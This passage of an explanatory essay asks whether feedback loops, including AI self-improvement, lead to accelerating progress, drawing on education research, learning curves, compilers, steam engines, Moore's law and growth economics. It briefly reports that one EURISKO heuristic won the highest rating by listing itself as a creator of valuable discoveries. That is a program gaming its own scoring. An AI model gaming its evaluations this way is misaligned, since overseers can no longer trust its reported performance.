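Economists also haven't found complementarity everywhere they have looked for it. In *Estimating the Technology of Children's Skill Formation*, Agostinelli and Wiswall estimated that at ages five to six, parental investment helps children with lower skills substantially more. If so, teaching at that age tends to narrow gaps in skill rather than widen them.

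### What happens to a head start

A more direct test is to give some children a head start and then no further help. Researchers usually report the lead in standard deviations, a measure of how much people differ from one another. On an IQ test, one standard deviation is 15 points.

*Persistence and Fadeout in the Impacts of Child and Adolescent Interventions* (Bailey, Duncan and colleagues, 2017) pooled evaluations of 67 early education programmes. *How General is Educational Intervention Fadeout?* (Watts, Hart and Bailey, 2025) pooled 87 randomised trials, including trials of programmes for older children and for social skills.

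| Average lead, in standard deviations | End of programme | Up to a year later | One to two years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 67 early education programmes (cognitive skills) | 0.23 | 0.10 | about 0.05 |
| 87 randomised trials (all skills) | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.07 |

Results for individual programs vary widely around these averages. Children who attended preschool in the Perry Preschool trial of the 1960s were 0.75 standard deviations, or about 11 points, ahead of the control group in IQ at age five, but only 0.08 standard deviations ahead at age eight. The Abecedarian Project, which began a decade later and gave children several years of intensive care and teaching, produced IQ gains that lasted well beyond age eight.

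Watts and his colleagues found hardly any features that predicted which gains last, among candidates such as the children's age, the programme's length and the skills it taught. The best predictor was the size of the initial lead. Six to twelve months later, about 46 percent of that lead remained, plus a constant 0.06, so a lead of 0.30 would shrink to about 0.20. Of 199 effects that started above 0.20, only 37 had not shrunk after a year. Faulty measurement doesn't seem to explain the pattern, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Persistence and Fade-Out of Educational Intervention Effects*.

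A lead can shrink because the children who had it fall back or because the others catch up, much as firms catch up by imitating a leader. Nearly all children eventually learn to count, so a programme that teaches counting at age four gives its pupils an advantage only until other children learn it at school. *The Nuffield Early Language Intervention (NELI) programme is associated with lasting improvements*, a follow-up of an English language programme, reports that both groups kept improving, but the comparison group improved more, and the lead narrowed from 0.33 to 0.22.

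For IQ, the psychologist John Protzko concluded that children fall back. In 2015 he combined about 40 trials with 7,584 young children. As UC Santa Barbara's *The Fadeout Effect* reports, he found that the children in the programmes lost their gains while the others did not catch up. He thinks intelligence adapts to the demands of a child's surroundings, so it rises during a demanding programme and sinks back afterwards. (Testers score IQ against other children of the same age, so a falling score can simply mean slower progress.)

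Protzko also examined whether such gains fade because the programmes improve only test-taking. He reanalysed a trial of 985 children that ran from birth to age three, and found that the programme had raised general intelligence, the factor behind performance on many different mental tests (Neuroscience News, *Environmental Intervention Can Temporarily Raise General Intelligence*). By age five, no effect remained. This counts against the idea that a more intelligent child will seek out harder problems and so become more intelligent still.

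Trials of a preschool mathematics course give another reason for doubt. Watts, Botvin and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Persistence and Fadeout Across Multi-Site RCTs of an Early Childhood Mathematics*, used data on about 4,000 children in five American cities. They found that the lead of children who took the course faded faster at sites where children learned more in the following year, presumably because good teaching helped the others catch up. If complementarity dominated, the lead should have lasted best where later teaching was good. Johnson and Jackson measured schooling and wages decades later, not test scores after one year, so both results may be right.

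Some benefits also seem to last longer than the gains in skill. Hart, Bailey and colleagues (2025), in *Childhood Interventions and Life Course Development*, gathered 29 programmes whose organisers had tracked the children into adulthood. The gains in skill faded considerably within two years, yet the participants did slightly better as adults, by about 0.04 standard deviations.

Bailey's team had suggested one way this could happen. A student who takes a course for a college entrance exam may forget it all within a year, but by then she is at a better college. The course helps her later in life through that opportunity, even if it didn't make her a better learner. Feedback of this kind is real, but an average of 0.04 is far from compounding.

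### Training the mind in general

Most of these programmes taught particular subjects or habits. Someone who wanted to get better at learning in general might instead try to train abilities that all learning uses, such as memory and attention. If that worked, the benefit would be very large, because every later subject would take less time to learn.

Companies have sold "brain training" on this promise. In *Do "Brain-Training" Programs Work?* (2016), Daniel Simons and colleagues reviewed the studies that the companies and their supporters cited. They found plenty of evidence that people improve at the tasks they practise, less that they improve at similar tasks (near transfer), and little that they improve at very different tasks (far transfer) or in everyday life.

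Giovanni Sala and colleagues then combined the results of earlier meta-analyses of working-memory exercises, video games, music and chess, in children and adults, in *Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training* (2019). Working-memory training did improve performance on other memory tasks. But the average effect on tasks unlike the training, known as far transfer, was zero once they allowed for placebo effects and for journals' tendency to publish positive results. The effect also no longer differed between programmes, so it is unlikely that one of them works while most do not.

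The longest follow-up comes from ACTIVE, an American trial that began in the late 1990s with about 2,800 people aged 65 or over. Each trained group had ten sessions in memory, reasoning or speed of visual processing. Ten years later, the reasoning and speed groups were still ahead on the ability they had practised, but the memory group had lost its lead. Training in one ability did not improve the other two.

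In 2026, researchers who had followed the participants' medical records for 20 years reported about 25 percent fewer dementia diagnoses among people who had received speed training and later refresher sessions. The other kinds of training had no such effect. If this result holds up, it matters a great deal for ageing, but it is evidence of slower decline rather than faster learning.

Ordinary schooling has a better record than brain training. Psychologists who pooled 42 datasets on more than 600,000 people estimated that an extra year of education raises IQ by about 1 to 5 points. The gains appeared in every broad type of ability they examined and persisted throughout life.

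The effects of schooling last while those of a preschool programme fade, probably in part because people who leave school early rarely get another chance to catch up, whereas children who miss preschool learn the same material a year later. School also takes up thousands of hours, and many jobs keep people using the skills they learned there, which would fit Protzko's view that intelligence rises and falls with the demands placed on it.

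Even so, a gain of a few points a year compounds only if each year of school makes the next one add more, and an average gain per year doesn't show whether that happens. The twelfth year of school also takes as long as the first and needs at least as many teachers.

### From seven digits to seventy-nine

In *Acquisition of a Memory Skill* (1980), Anders Ericsson, William Chase and Steve Faloon followed one undergraduate, S.F., closely enough to see what improved. His memory and intelligence were average for a student. They read him random digits at one per second, and he repeated them in order. The next list was one digit longer if he got them all right and one digit shorter if he made a mistake.

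At first he could repeat about seven digits, like most people. He practised for about an hour a day, three to five days a week, for over a year and a half. After more than 230 hours, he could repeat about 79.

S.F. was a keen long-distance runner, and he began to turn groups of digits into running times. He remembered 3492 as 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, close to the world record for the mile. When a group made no sense as a time, he often read it as somebody's age. Once he had too many groups to keep track of, he arranged them into clusters, and later arranged those into larger clusters. This is about as close as the experiment comes to recursion, since he was applying his grouping method to groups it had already produced.

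His basic memory capacity doesn't seem to have grown. Even at the end, he almost never put more than four digits into a group. When the researchers switched from digits to letters after three months of practice, his span dropped back to about six consonants, because he couldn't group letters as running times.

His progress on digits wasn't explosive either. On average, he added one digit for about every three hours of practice. At that pace, going from seven digits to 14 takes about 22 hours, and from 28 to 56 about 90. His methods kept getting better, but mostly they let him keep improving where most people would have stopped.

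### Why practice pays less and less

For most skills, improvement slows much more than S.F.'s did. Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom (1981), in *Mechanisms of Skill Acquisition and the Law of Practice*, collected results from tasks as different as rolling cigars, reading upside-down text and playing a card game. They found that the time a task takes usually falls along a curve of this form:

T = T₁ × N^(−b)

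In the formula T = T₁N⁻ᵇ, T is the time the latest attempt takes, T₁ is the time the first took, N is the number of attempts so far, and b sets how quickly practice shortens the time. Doubling the number of attempts always cuts the time by the same percentage, which is 20 percent if b is 0.32. A job that takes ten minutes at first then takes eight on the second attempt, 6.4 on the fourth and a little over one minute on the 1,024th. The first doubling takes one extra attempt and saves two minutes, while the tenth takes 512 extra attempts and saves 16 seconds.

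(Other psychologists later argued that the curves of individual people fit a different equation better, in which each attempt removes a fixed share of whatever improvement is still possible. That is the half-life pattern of Schneiderman's soldering defects, and gains shrink under it too.)

Newell and Rosenbloom explained the slowdown by the patterns a learner picks up. A beginner quickly learns the patterns that come up often. A chess player, for example, soon knows the usual openings but may play for months before meeting a particular endgame twice. Larger patterns save more time when they occur, but the larger they are, the less often they occur.

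Practice contains a small feedback loop, because someone who works faster fits more attempts into an hour. We can compare this loop with the threshold from the research equation by treating speed as the technology and attempts as the effort. With b at 0.32, λ is 1 and β is about 3.1, so the returns are about 0.32, well below the 1 that acceleration requires. Progress therefore keeps slowing, although the loop means that each doubling of the hours spent practising eventually cuts the time per attempt by about 28 percent instead of 20.

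A change of method can restart improvement, as it did several times for S.F. People who could find new methods ever faster would avoid the slowdown in the learning curve. But the failures of far transfer suggest that learning one skill well usually gives little help in finding the methods that another skill needs.

### Brains, copies and lifetimes

It's unclear how much of this would apply to a learner that isn't human. S.F. could change his methods but not the brain that used them. Yudkowsky expected a self-improving AI to escape that limit, which nobody can test on people. The experiments do show that a person can increase one ability elevenfold while the brain stays much the same, so better methods alone can produce large gains in a narrow field.

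Skills also pass very slowly from one person to another, whereas copying a trained AI model copies its skills too. Chase and Ericsson later taught S.F.'s system for memorizing digits to another runner, known as D.D., who eventually passed 100 digits. D.D. didn't have to invent the method, but he still needed hundreds of hours of practice. Every child likewise has to learn reading and arithmetic from the beginning. If each generation became 10 percent better at teaching the next, and a generation takes 25 years, the quality of teaching would double only about every 180 years.

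The length of a career also limits how much people can improve through practice. After the first year of a 40-year career, there is time for only a little over five more doublings of practice. If each doubling cuts the time a task takes by 20 percent, these would cut it by about 70 percent in total. An AI could get through many more doublings by running a thousand copies at once, if its developers could combine what the copies learned.

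The fading of children's gains is weak evidence about AI, because much of it comes from classmates catching up or from a change of surroundings, and a stored model doesn't forget. Shrinking returns to practice are more likely to apply to AI, because they arise partly from the tasks. A thousand copies of a model would reach a rare chess endgame sooner than one player, but they would still have to search for it. If they learned along the same curve, a thousand times as much practice would make them about nine times as fast, and another ninefold gain would take a million copies.

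## Have technologies that help to make themselves taken off?

People who find better ways to learn still have to use them with the same brain, but engineers can use a technology to build its replacement. In *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008), a post from the debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky suggested judging how strong such a loop is by imagining that engineers were given a much better version of the technology they work on, and asking how much faster they would improve it. This is like asking how a $10,000 windfall would affect someone's income. If she always invests half of any money she finds, her income rises permanently, but if she buys a $100 bond every year whatever happens, the windfall makes no long-term difference.

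### Software that works on itself

A compiler is itself a program, so it can compile its own source code. If a new version makes other programs run 20 percent faster, compiling it with itself makes it run 20 percent faster too. But it still translates code by the same rules, so compiling it again produces the same machine code and no further speedup. The developers of GCC, a widely used free compiler, use this fact to catch errors. They compile it three times and check that the second and third results are identical.

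Further gains have to come from whoever writes the rules. In 1998 the computer scientist Todd Proebsting estimated, not entirely seriously, that this work doubles the speed of programs every 18 years. Scott (2001), in *On Proebsting's Law*, explains that he assumed a fourfold gain from 36 years of research. When Scott switched a compiler's optimisations on and off, they made ordinary programs 3.3 times as fast and scientific ones 8.1 times. Over 45 years, that comes to roughly 3 and 5 percent a year, while hardware was improving by 60 percent a year. (The test slightly underrates compilers, since even with its optimisations off, this one used some clever methods.)

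A blog post with the same title, *On Proebsting's Law* (2022), compares the 2010 and 2020 versions of another compiler, LLVM. On a library for processing 3D models, the code produced by the newer version mostly ran 10 to 20 percent faster, but compiling took more than twice as long. Programmers had already tuned this library by hand, so ordinary code may gain more. Even if compiling itself made the newer compiler 20 percent faster, that would offset only a small part of the extra time. A faster compiler also does little to help its developers think of new optimisations, so the feedback loop depends mostly on people or, more recently, on AI systems that write optimisations.

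Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, tried to make a program improve its own rules. His first attempt, AM, started from set theory and rediscovered ideas such as prime numbers. It followed about 250 heuristics, or rules of thumb, for finding interesting concepts. AM couldn't change its heuristics, and they became less useful as it moved away from the mathematics they were written for.

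Its successor, EURISKO, stored heuristics in the same format as its other concepts. George Johnson's account for the Alicia Patterson Foundation compares each concept to a box with slots for information. A heuristic for making narrower versions of promising concepts could therefore do the same to heuristics, including itself.

EURISKO is best known for designing fleets for the space combat game Traveller. Lenat gave it descriptions of 146 concepts from the game, and its fleets won a national tournament in 1981 and 1982. The organisers had changed the rules a week before the second tournament. But Lenat regularly went through EURISKO's results and threw out bad ideas, and he gave himself about 60 percent of the credit for the first win. He also reported that one heuristic had reached the highest possible rating by looking for valuable discoveries and adding itself to the list of their creators.

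For decades nobody else could check how the program worked, because Lenat's papers left out most of the technical details and he said he hadn't kept a copy of the code. In *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*, White_Flame describes finding the code in a Stanford archive in 2023, after Lenat's death. Another enthusiast has since run EURISKO with almost no changes, but a later version that Lenat developed at Xerox is probably lost. The published accounts describe individual discoveries but don't show whether the heuristics EURISKO wrote helped it write more heuristics faster, so we can't estimate its k.

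The reasons EURISKO stalled are better documented, and they show that people were still providing most of what it needed to improve itself. Every subject required many new concepts and starting heuristics, as Alex_Altair, Swimmer963 and cubefox note in LessWrong's encyclopedia entry on the program. Lenat and John Seely Brown also argued in 1984 that AM had benefited from being written in Lisp, where a small change to a short mathematical definition often gives another meaningful definition. A small change to a long heuristic usually gives nonsense, so Lenat had to design a new format for EURISKO's heuristics. He then started Cyc, a huge database of common-sense knowledge originally meant to supply what EURISKO lacked.

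### Engines and machine tools

Thomas Newcomen's steam engine, introduced in 1712, pumped water out of mines. Many were coal mines, so the engines helped to produce their own fuel. Coal later became the main fuel for making iron, which was used to build more engines. Britain's coal output rose from about 3 million tons in 1700 to 15 million in 1800.

The engines themselves improved much more slowly. The economic historian Robert Allen estimates in *The British Industrial Revolution in Global Perspective* (2009) that the first ones burned about 45 pounds of coal to deliver one horsepower for an hour. By the middle of the nineteenth century, the best needed about two pounds. Efficiency therefore doubled about four and a half times in roughly 140 years, or about once every 30 years.

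Cheap coal probably even weakened the incentive to improve steam engines. An engine at a coal mine could burn small pieces that nobody would buy, so its owner had little reason to pay for a more efficient one. Much of the progress came from Cornwall, where copper and tin mines had to bring in coal by sea. Engineers there began publishing monthly comparisons of their engines in 1811, and average efficiency roughly tripled by the 1840s before levelling off. Physics also limited further gains. An engine that burns two pounds of coal per horsepower-hour already turns about a tenth of the coal's energy into work, so efficiency could not double many more times, even in a perfect engine.

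A better engine also required better tools. James Watt's design needed an accurately round cylinder, and he couldn't get one until the ironmaster John Wilkinson built a new boring machine in the 1770s. Wilkinson then used one of Watt's first engines to blow air into a furnace that made iron.

Machine tools, such as lathes and milling machines, cut metal parts, including parts for other machine tools. A lathe tends to copy its own errors into whatever it makes, so toolmakers needed ways to make parts more accurate than the tools they used. The English engineer Joseph Whitworth popularised a method that starts with three roughly flat metal plates. A worker rubs them together in pairs and scrapes off the high spots. Two plates can fit each other even if one bulges and the other is hollow, but three can fit in every pairing only if all of them are flat. Toolmakers could then use these plates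 as a standard to build more accurate machines.

Nathan Rosenberg's *Technological Change in the Machine Tool Industry, 1840–1910* (1963) explains why American machine tools kept improving. Makers of guns, sewing machines, bicycles and cars had to cut metal in similar ways, so toolmakers carried solutions from one industry to another. During the Civil War, for example, a gun manufacturer needed a better way to cut spiral grooves into drills. Joseph Brown designed a milling machine for the job that could also cut gears and many other parts. Around 1900 a new kind of steel let tools cut several times as fast. Existing machines couldn't withstand the strain, so toolmakers had to redesign them.

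Machine tools are therefore a clear case of a technology that helps to improve itself, although Rosenberg's history doesn't give the figures needed to estimate the strength of the loop. Much of the pressure to improve came from outside the loop, from customers who supplied the money and the problems that led to new designs, much as Hanson thought the users of Engelbart's software should have done.

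### Computers that design computers

Engineers have used computers for decades to lay out chips, check them for errors and simulate new ways of making them. Moore's law has held for more than half a century, as Our World in Data shows. But the number of people working on chips has also grown.

Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and two other economists worked to separate these effects in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2017). They define research productivity as a technology's percentage growth rate divided by the number of researchers. Productivity is constant if the same number of researchers can keep growth steady.

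For chips, the economists assumed steady growth of 35 percent a year. They added up semiconductor research spending by 30 chipmakers and 11 equipment manufacturers, then divided it by the average income of college-educated men to get an "effective" number of researchers. This number rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. Thorstad cited that increase against Bostrom, and it is also the lead result in the version published in 2020. Since growth was assumed to be steady while the number of researchers rose, research productivity halved about every ten years. The increase is eightfold if each firm's research is counted only in proportion to the share of its patents that are for chips, and 26-fold with a broader measure.

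They found similar declines almost everywhere they looked:

| | Period | Growth in research effort | Yearly change in research productivity | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | 1971–2014 | 18-fold | −6.8% | 0.2 |
| Corn yields (seed research only) | 1969–2009 | 23-fold | −9.9% | 7.2 |
| Wheat yields (seed research only) | 1969–2009 | 6-fold | −6.1% | 6.8 |
| Cotton yields (including crop protection) | 1969–2009 | 1.7-fold | +1.3% | −0.9 |
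| New drugs approved | 1970–2015 | 9-fold | −3.5% | – |
| Sales of listed American firms | three decades | 4-fold | −11.1% | 1.1 |
| American economy | 1930–2015 | 23-fold | −5.3% | 3.4 |

Cotton is the exception, but only when research on pesticides and herbicides is included. In medical research, the number of years of life saved per 100,000 people for each published clinical trial on cancer rose from 1975 to the mid-1980s, then fell from more than eight to just over one by 2006.

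The last column gives the β of the research equation, with λ assumed to be 1. By this measure, chip research gets harder much more slowly than research in the economy as a whole. The productivity of chip research still fell quickly because the industry increased its spending so much and advanced so fast.

We can use β to estimate how well the loop from chips to better chips would have worked if research effort had stayed at its 1971 level. The estimate of β already includes any help that engineers got from faster computers, because the economists compared spending with results. With a β of 0.2, each doubling would have taken about 15 percent longer than the one before. By 2014, chips would have had about a thousand times as many transistors as in 1971, instead of three million times. The technical loop was therefore below the threshold, and growing budgets sustained Moore's law. Demand for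 better chips funded those budgets, so there was also a loop through money, but it depended on customers in the rest of the economy.

### Do these figures measure ideas?

As with Bostrom's recalcitrance, the result depends partly on the unit. In *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, Guzey, Rischel and colleagues calculate that research productivity rose 64,000-fold if each idea adds a fixed number of transistors. They also complain that the economists switched measures for medicine, counting years of life instead of percentage growth.

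According to a chapter published by the OECD, agricultural research in the United States stayed roughly constant between 1980 and 2008, while corn yields rose by about 1.5 bushels per acre every year. As yields grew, that annual gain fell from 1.5 percent to 1 percent. One can call this steady progress or a decline in research productivity, depending on whether one measures the gains in bushels or percentages.

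The strength of a feedback loop, and so whether it accelerates, depends on how the technology responds to effort. If constant effort brings constant absolute gains, β in the research equation is 1, however many ideas we divide those gains into.

Errors in measuring effort matter more. Guzey and his colleagues show that the 18-fold increase could disappear under a few assumptions, such as that half of the chip patents have nothing to do with Moore's law, or that the most talented engineers have moved to software. They offer this as an exercise and think it extremely unlikely that the effort per doubling really stayed constant. Alston and Pardey (2022), in *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find?*, object that the economists compare each year's growth with the same year's research, although research can take a long time to affect growth. A fixed delay wouldn't change the trend for chips much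 if effort grew steadily, but it could matter for technologies with more uneven funding.

The figures for the whole economy are the most doubtful. They use total factor productivity, which tracks the growth in output that doesn't come from extra workers or equipment. Guzey's team notes that this measure fell by about 2 percent in the United States between 1973 and 1982, while the number of transistors on a chip rose from 3,500 to 134,000. A recession can lower the measure even if technology hasn't got worse.

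The patent data are more encouraging. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, followed American firms over 45 years and found that the number of patents for a given amount of research was rising. According to an Asterisk article based on an earlier version of the study, firms also produce three times as many breakthrough patents per research dollar as in 1977. A breakthrough patent differs from those before it and resembles those after it. If good inventions are still plentiful, the trouble may be that fewer of them reach widespread use. That would also weaken a feedback loop, because inventions that aren't used can't help anyone make new ones.

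Chips are the least disputed case. Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025) argue in *The Rising Returns to R&D* that ideas in general are not getting harder to find. But they accept that research becomes less productive in some narrow fields, and give transistor counts as their example (conclusion quoted by the blogger himaginary, 2025, in *研究開発の収益の上昇*).

### If the engineers ran on their own chips

In his 2008 post, Yudkowsky asked how much chip engineers depend on good computers. He imagined Intel's engineers working with computers from 1998, or with computers from 2018 in sealed boxes so that they couldn't copy the design. He guessed that the time to double computing power, which he put at 18 months, would rise to about 19 months with the older computers and fall to about 17 with the newer ones. Doubling every 18 months makes computers about a hundred times as powerful in ten years, so he was guessing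 that a hundredfold improvement in computers would make research about 6 percent faster, an elasticity of roughly 0.01.

Yudkowsky had no data from Intel. One reader replied that nobody could simulate a modern chip on a 1998 computer. Yudkowsky answered that Intel could connect many old computers, though he allowed that simulating the physics of new manufacturing methods might be a problem. Both may have been partly right, because losing an essential tool can set work back far more than improving that tool speeds it up.

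Yudkowsky then imagined that the engineers are programs running on the chips they design. Everyone else in the economy runs on these chips too, and the factories use robots that speed up as the chips do. He assumed that Moore's law depends on the time the engineers experience, not calendar time. The first doubling of chip speed takes 18 months and, as in Solomonoff's example, each later doubling takes half as long as the last, so all the doublings fit into three years.

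In this scenario, if the engineers received chips that were six doublings ahead, progress would become 64 times as fast. A long delay would hardly matter. Yudkowsky supposed that chips might stop improving in 2020 until the engineers had done ten years of work on a breakthrough. After eight doublings since 2008, they would think 256 times as fast, so that work would take about two weeks.

The falling productivity of chip research wouldn't prevent this explosion either. With a β of 0.2 and a fixed staff, each doubling would take about 15 percent more of the engineers' own time than the last one, but they would think twice as fast as during the last one. The whole series of doublings would take about three and a half years instead of three.

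A much bigger weakness is the assumption that everything speeds up together. If nine of the first 18 months go to building work and chemical processes that faster computers can't speed up, each doubling will take at least nine months, however fast the engineers think. The pace of progress could then at most double. Yudkowsky himself called the scenario unrealistic and used it only to show what a strong loop would look like. Intel's real engineers use computers but don't run on them, so their loop is far weaker.

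### People, ideas and more people

The largest loop of this kind includes all of humanity, and the economist Michael Kremer described it in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). He assumed that everyone has the same chance of coming up with a useful idea and that others can copy it. In his model, better technology produces more food, and the population grows until people are about as poor as before. Twice as many people have twice as many ideas, so technology and population both grow twice as fast. The model gives much the same curve as von Foerster's and adds an economic explanation for it.

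Kremer compared his model with population estimates going back to one million BC. The population growth rate rose roughly in proportion to population until the 1960s. He also compared populations that rising seas had separated at the end of the last ice age. By 1500, according to his figures, the connected landmass of Europe, Asia and Africa had about 4.9 people per square kilometre, the Americas 0.36 and Australia 0.03. On tiny Flinders Island, near Tasmania, everyone had died out. The larger populations had made more progress, as the model predicts. But the comparison covers only a handful of cases, and the larger landmasses may also have had better crops and animals to domesticate.

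In *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), Hanson described the same history as a series of jumps. In one version of his model, the world economy doubled about every 224,000 years while people lived by hunting and every 909 years once they farmed. Under industry, the doubling time was approaching 6.3 years, though in later essays he put the actual figure at about 15. Growth was steady within each period, and each jump made it more than a hundred times as fast. If another jump of this size started from today's pace, the economy would double every three to six weeks. This estimate extrapolates from only two earlier jumps, and Hanson called the evidence weak.

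David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), written for the foundation Open Philanthropy, returned to a smooth curve but added random shocks. Roodman fitted this model to estimates of world output since 10,000 BC and found that each doubling of output raised the growth rate by nearly half. In terms of the research equation, λ − β would be about 0.55, well above the threshold. In his central projection, output reached infinity in 2047. He took this as a sign that the world economy may be less stable than it looks, not as a literal forecast, and noted that growth since the 1970s had been slower than his model predicted.

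We can't tell from the ancient data which description is right. Estimates collected by the US Census Bureau put the world's population at between 1 and 10 million people in 10,000 BC and between 170 and 400 million in the year 1. Depending on which figures we choose, the population doubled every 1,200 to 2,400 years on average. Figures for output are even less certain. Hanson used a series by the economist Brad DeLong, who inferred ancient incomes partly from population growth, so the series isn't independent evidence that the two rose together.

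Ben Garfinkel reviewed this evidence in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) and found little support for smooth acceleration before the industrial revolution. A long period of slow, uneven growth followed by one large jump fits the evidence about as well. Nobody disputes that growth became much faster after 1800. *Where I have landed on "ideas getting harder to find"* argues that this faster growth is compatible with Bloom's finding that ideas got harder to find, because for most of history people's ability to find them improved even faster.

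The acceleration ended when higher incomes stopped leading to more children. In poor societies, more food meant more children survived. As countries grew richer, parents could expect nearly all their children to live, spent more on educating each one, and had fewer of them. Women's wages also rose, so they gave up more income if they left work. Women had about five children on average in the early 1960s and fewer than two and a half by the early 2020s.

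Kremer built this change into his model. At low incomes, population growth rises with income, and at high incomes it falls. Once higher income reduces population growth, the loop slows growth instead of speeding it up. This can happen even while people keep having and sharing useful ideas.

Technology kept advancing because a growing share of people and money went into research. Bloom and his colleagues estimate that American research effort rose 23-fold between the 1930s and the 2000s, while the country's population less than tripled. The share going into research can't keep rising forever. AI could turn the gains from research into more research, since a developer that earns more can buy more computers and use them to run more AI researchers.

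## How far does a gain in one ability spread to others?

Decades of Moore's law have made calculation almost free, but a haircut still takes as long as it did in 1971. Gains from AI could be similarly uneven. A system that becomes extremely good at improving algorithms might also speed up the rest of research and the economy, or it might leave most of them unchanged.

### When one part of a job speeds up

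Suppose a chair takes ten hours of work, seven to cut and sand the parts and three to assemble them. A machine that makes the parts twice as fast reduces the total to 6.5 hours, so the workshop can make about 1.5 times as many chairs. With a machine ten times as fast, it can make 2.7 times as many, and with one a hundred times as fast, 3.26 times as many. Even if the parts took no time, each chair would still need three hours of assembly, so the workshop could make at most 10/3 (about 3.3) times as many chairs. Computer engineers call this limit Amdahl's law.

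Making a machine faster at the work it already does soon stops helping much, but having it take over more of the work helps more and more. If it did 90 percent of the work instantly, output could reach at most ten times its old level, and at 99 percent the limit would be a hundred times. So two people who agree that AI will soon do most of a job can still expect very different gains in output.

The gain also depends on what the workers replaced by the machine do next. If seven of ten workers made parts and they go home once the machine arrives, the other three assemble as many chairs as before and output doesn't rise. The whole gain comes from moving the seven to assembly. Similarly, an AI laboratory would gain less from automatic coding if its programmers weren't very good at choosing experiments.

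### Weak links

Extra chair legs can't make up for missing assembly in the workshop, but other tasks can partly replace one another. More accurate cutting, for example, might leave less to fix during assembly. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma). If one input becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to another, buyers increase the amount they use of it relative to the other by σ percent. When σ is zero, the mix never changes. When σ is below one, the scarcer input limits output, however plentiful the other becomes.

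Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, call tasks with a σ below one "weak links". Suppose some tasks, which account for a share s of all spending, become infinitely productive while the amount of other work stays the same. Output then rises by this factor:

gain = (1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

The table gives the gain for three values of s:

| σ | s = 2% | s = 33% | s = 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
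| 0.3 | 1.01 times | 1.19 times | 1.7 times |
| 0.5 | 1.02 times | 1.5 times | 3.3 times |
| 0.75 | 1.06 times | 3.4 times | 37 times |
| 0.9 | 1.2 times | 38 times | about 51,000 times |
| 1 | no limit | no limit | no limit |

Software makes up about 2 percent of the American economy, and a third is a rough figure for all the work people could do remotely on a computer. At a σ of 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti prefer, infinitely good AI for all such work would raise output by less than a fifth. The formula leaves out people who move to other jobs, so the eventual gain could be a good deal larger. (In the workshop, σ was zero and the entire gain came from moving people.)

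Jones and Tonetti base their σ on estimates of how easily machines can replace workers. Most of these estimates lie between 0.3 and 0.7, and they argue that individual tasks are even harder to substitute for one another. They also cite spending on computers as evidence. When σ is below one, people spend a smaller share of their money on something as it gets cheaper, because they don't buy enough extra to make up for the lower price. Information technology's share of American business income rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s, then fell to 3.0 percent, even though computing power kept growing very quickly.

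The economists attribute growth mainly to giving machines more tasks. If businesses had automated nothing new after 1950 but machines had improved at the pace they did, the American private sector would have had 87 percent less productivity growth through 2023. This estimate is fragile because it relies on ChatGPT's answers about how many tasks businesses had automated. The economists also conclude that machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs. If automation went half as fast as ChatGPT reported, that minimum falls to 0.1 percentage points.

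Jones and Tonetti then simulate future growth, with machines helping to produce both goods and new ideas. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth in income per person rises from 2 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, incomes become infinite around 2060. Incomes explode only when machines take over the last weak links. If 3 percent of tasks always need people, growth speeds up for decades and then falls back towards the rate at which people get better at those tasks.

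In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) attributes much of the gap between economists' modest forecasts and the AI industry's large ones to weak links. Both sides can accept the formula and still disagree about σ. In the last column of the table, raising σ from 0.5 to 0.9 increases the gain from a factor of three to a factor of tens of thousands. If AI can find ways around its bottlenecks, as Yudkowsky expected, estimates of σ based on past machines may be too low.

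AI's risks could arrive quickly even if its benefits arrive slowly. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Charles Jones points out that damage to a single link in the economy can be very costly. An AI that is superhuman only at software could help someone attack the financial system long before it made anyone much richer.

### Research that runs ahead of everything else

The same unevenness could appear within AI. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capability, which helps improve AI algorithms, from broad capability, which is useful in the wider economy. In their model, only narrow capability contributes to further AI research, so research can accelerate without broad capability accelerating.

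Better algorithms usually raise both efficiency and broad capability. Suppose a 1 percent gain in algorithmic efficiency, which lets AI reach the same level with less computing, always raises broad capability by 0.5 percent. Broad capability then grows half as fast as efficiency and accelerates whenever efficiency does. Efficiency could accelerate without broad capability doing the same only if the 0.5 percent effect shrank quickly as algorithms improved.

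For example, suppose the research loop has a total strength of 1.2, above the threshold of 1, and the pass-through starts at 0.5 and falls by 0.3 percent for each 1 percent gain in efficiency. After a tenfold gain in efficiency, algorithms are improving about 1.6 times as fast as at the start. But the pass-through has halved to 0.25, so broad capability is growing about a fifth more slowly than at the start. Broad capability accelerates only if the strength of the loop, minus the rate at which the pass-through falls, is above 1, and here the result is 1.2 − 0.3, or 0.9.

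Gains might spread less to other abilities over time, because practical skills need data that are hard to collect, while a computer can check in minutes whether a new algorithm runs faster. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one, and expect it to favour tasks that computers can easily check, such as programming, games and mathematics. A narrow acceleration would still affect the real economy, and they call their clean division between narrow and broad a strong simplification.

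A narrow acceleration might also turn into a broad one. While trying to raise its benchmark scores, an AI could discover a way to learn from far fewer examples, which would help with almost everything. In a note for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, two of the economists write that the evidence for narrowness and other possible obstacles to acceleration isn't overwhelming.

### Progress on one component

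Narrow progress can also stall the research loop itself. In the earlier example of a growth spurt, training an AI model took two steps that used equal amounts of computing, and AI could improve only the second. Cunningham and colleagues write the efficiency of the whole process, A, in terms of the two steps:

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

We can follow the example through with the same invented strengths, setting every quantity to 1 at the start:

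| Efficiency of the improved step | Efficiency of the whole process | Growth rate of the improved step | Growth rate of the whole process |
|---|---|---|---|
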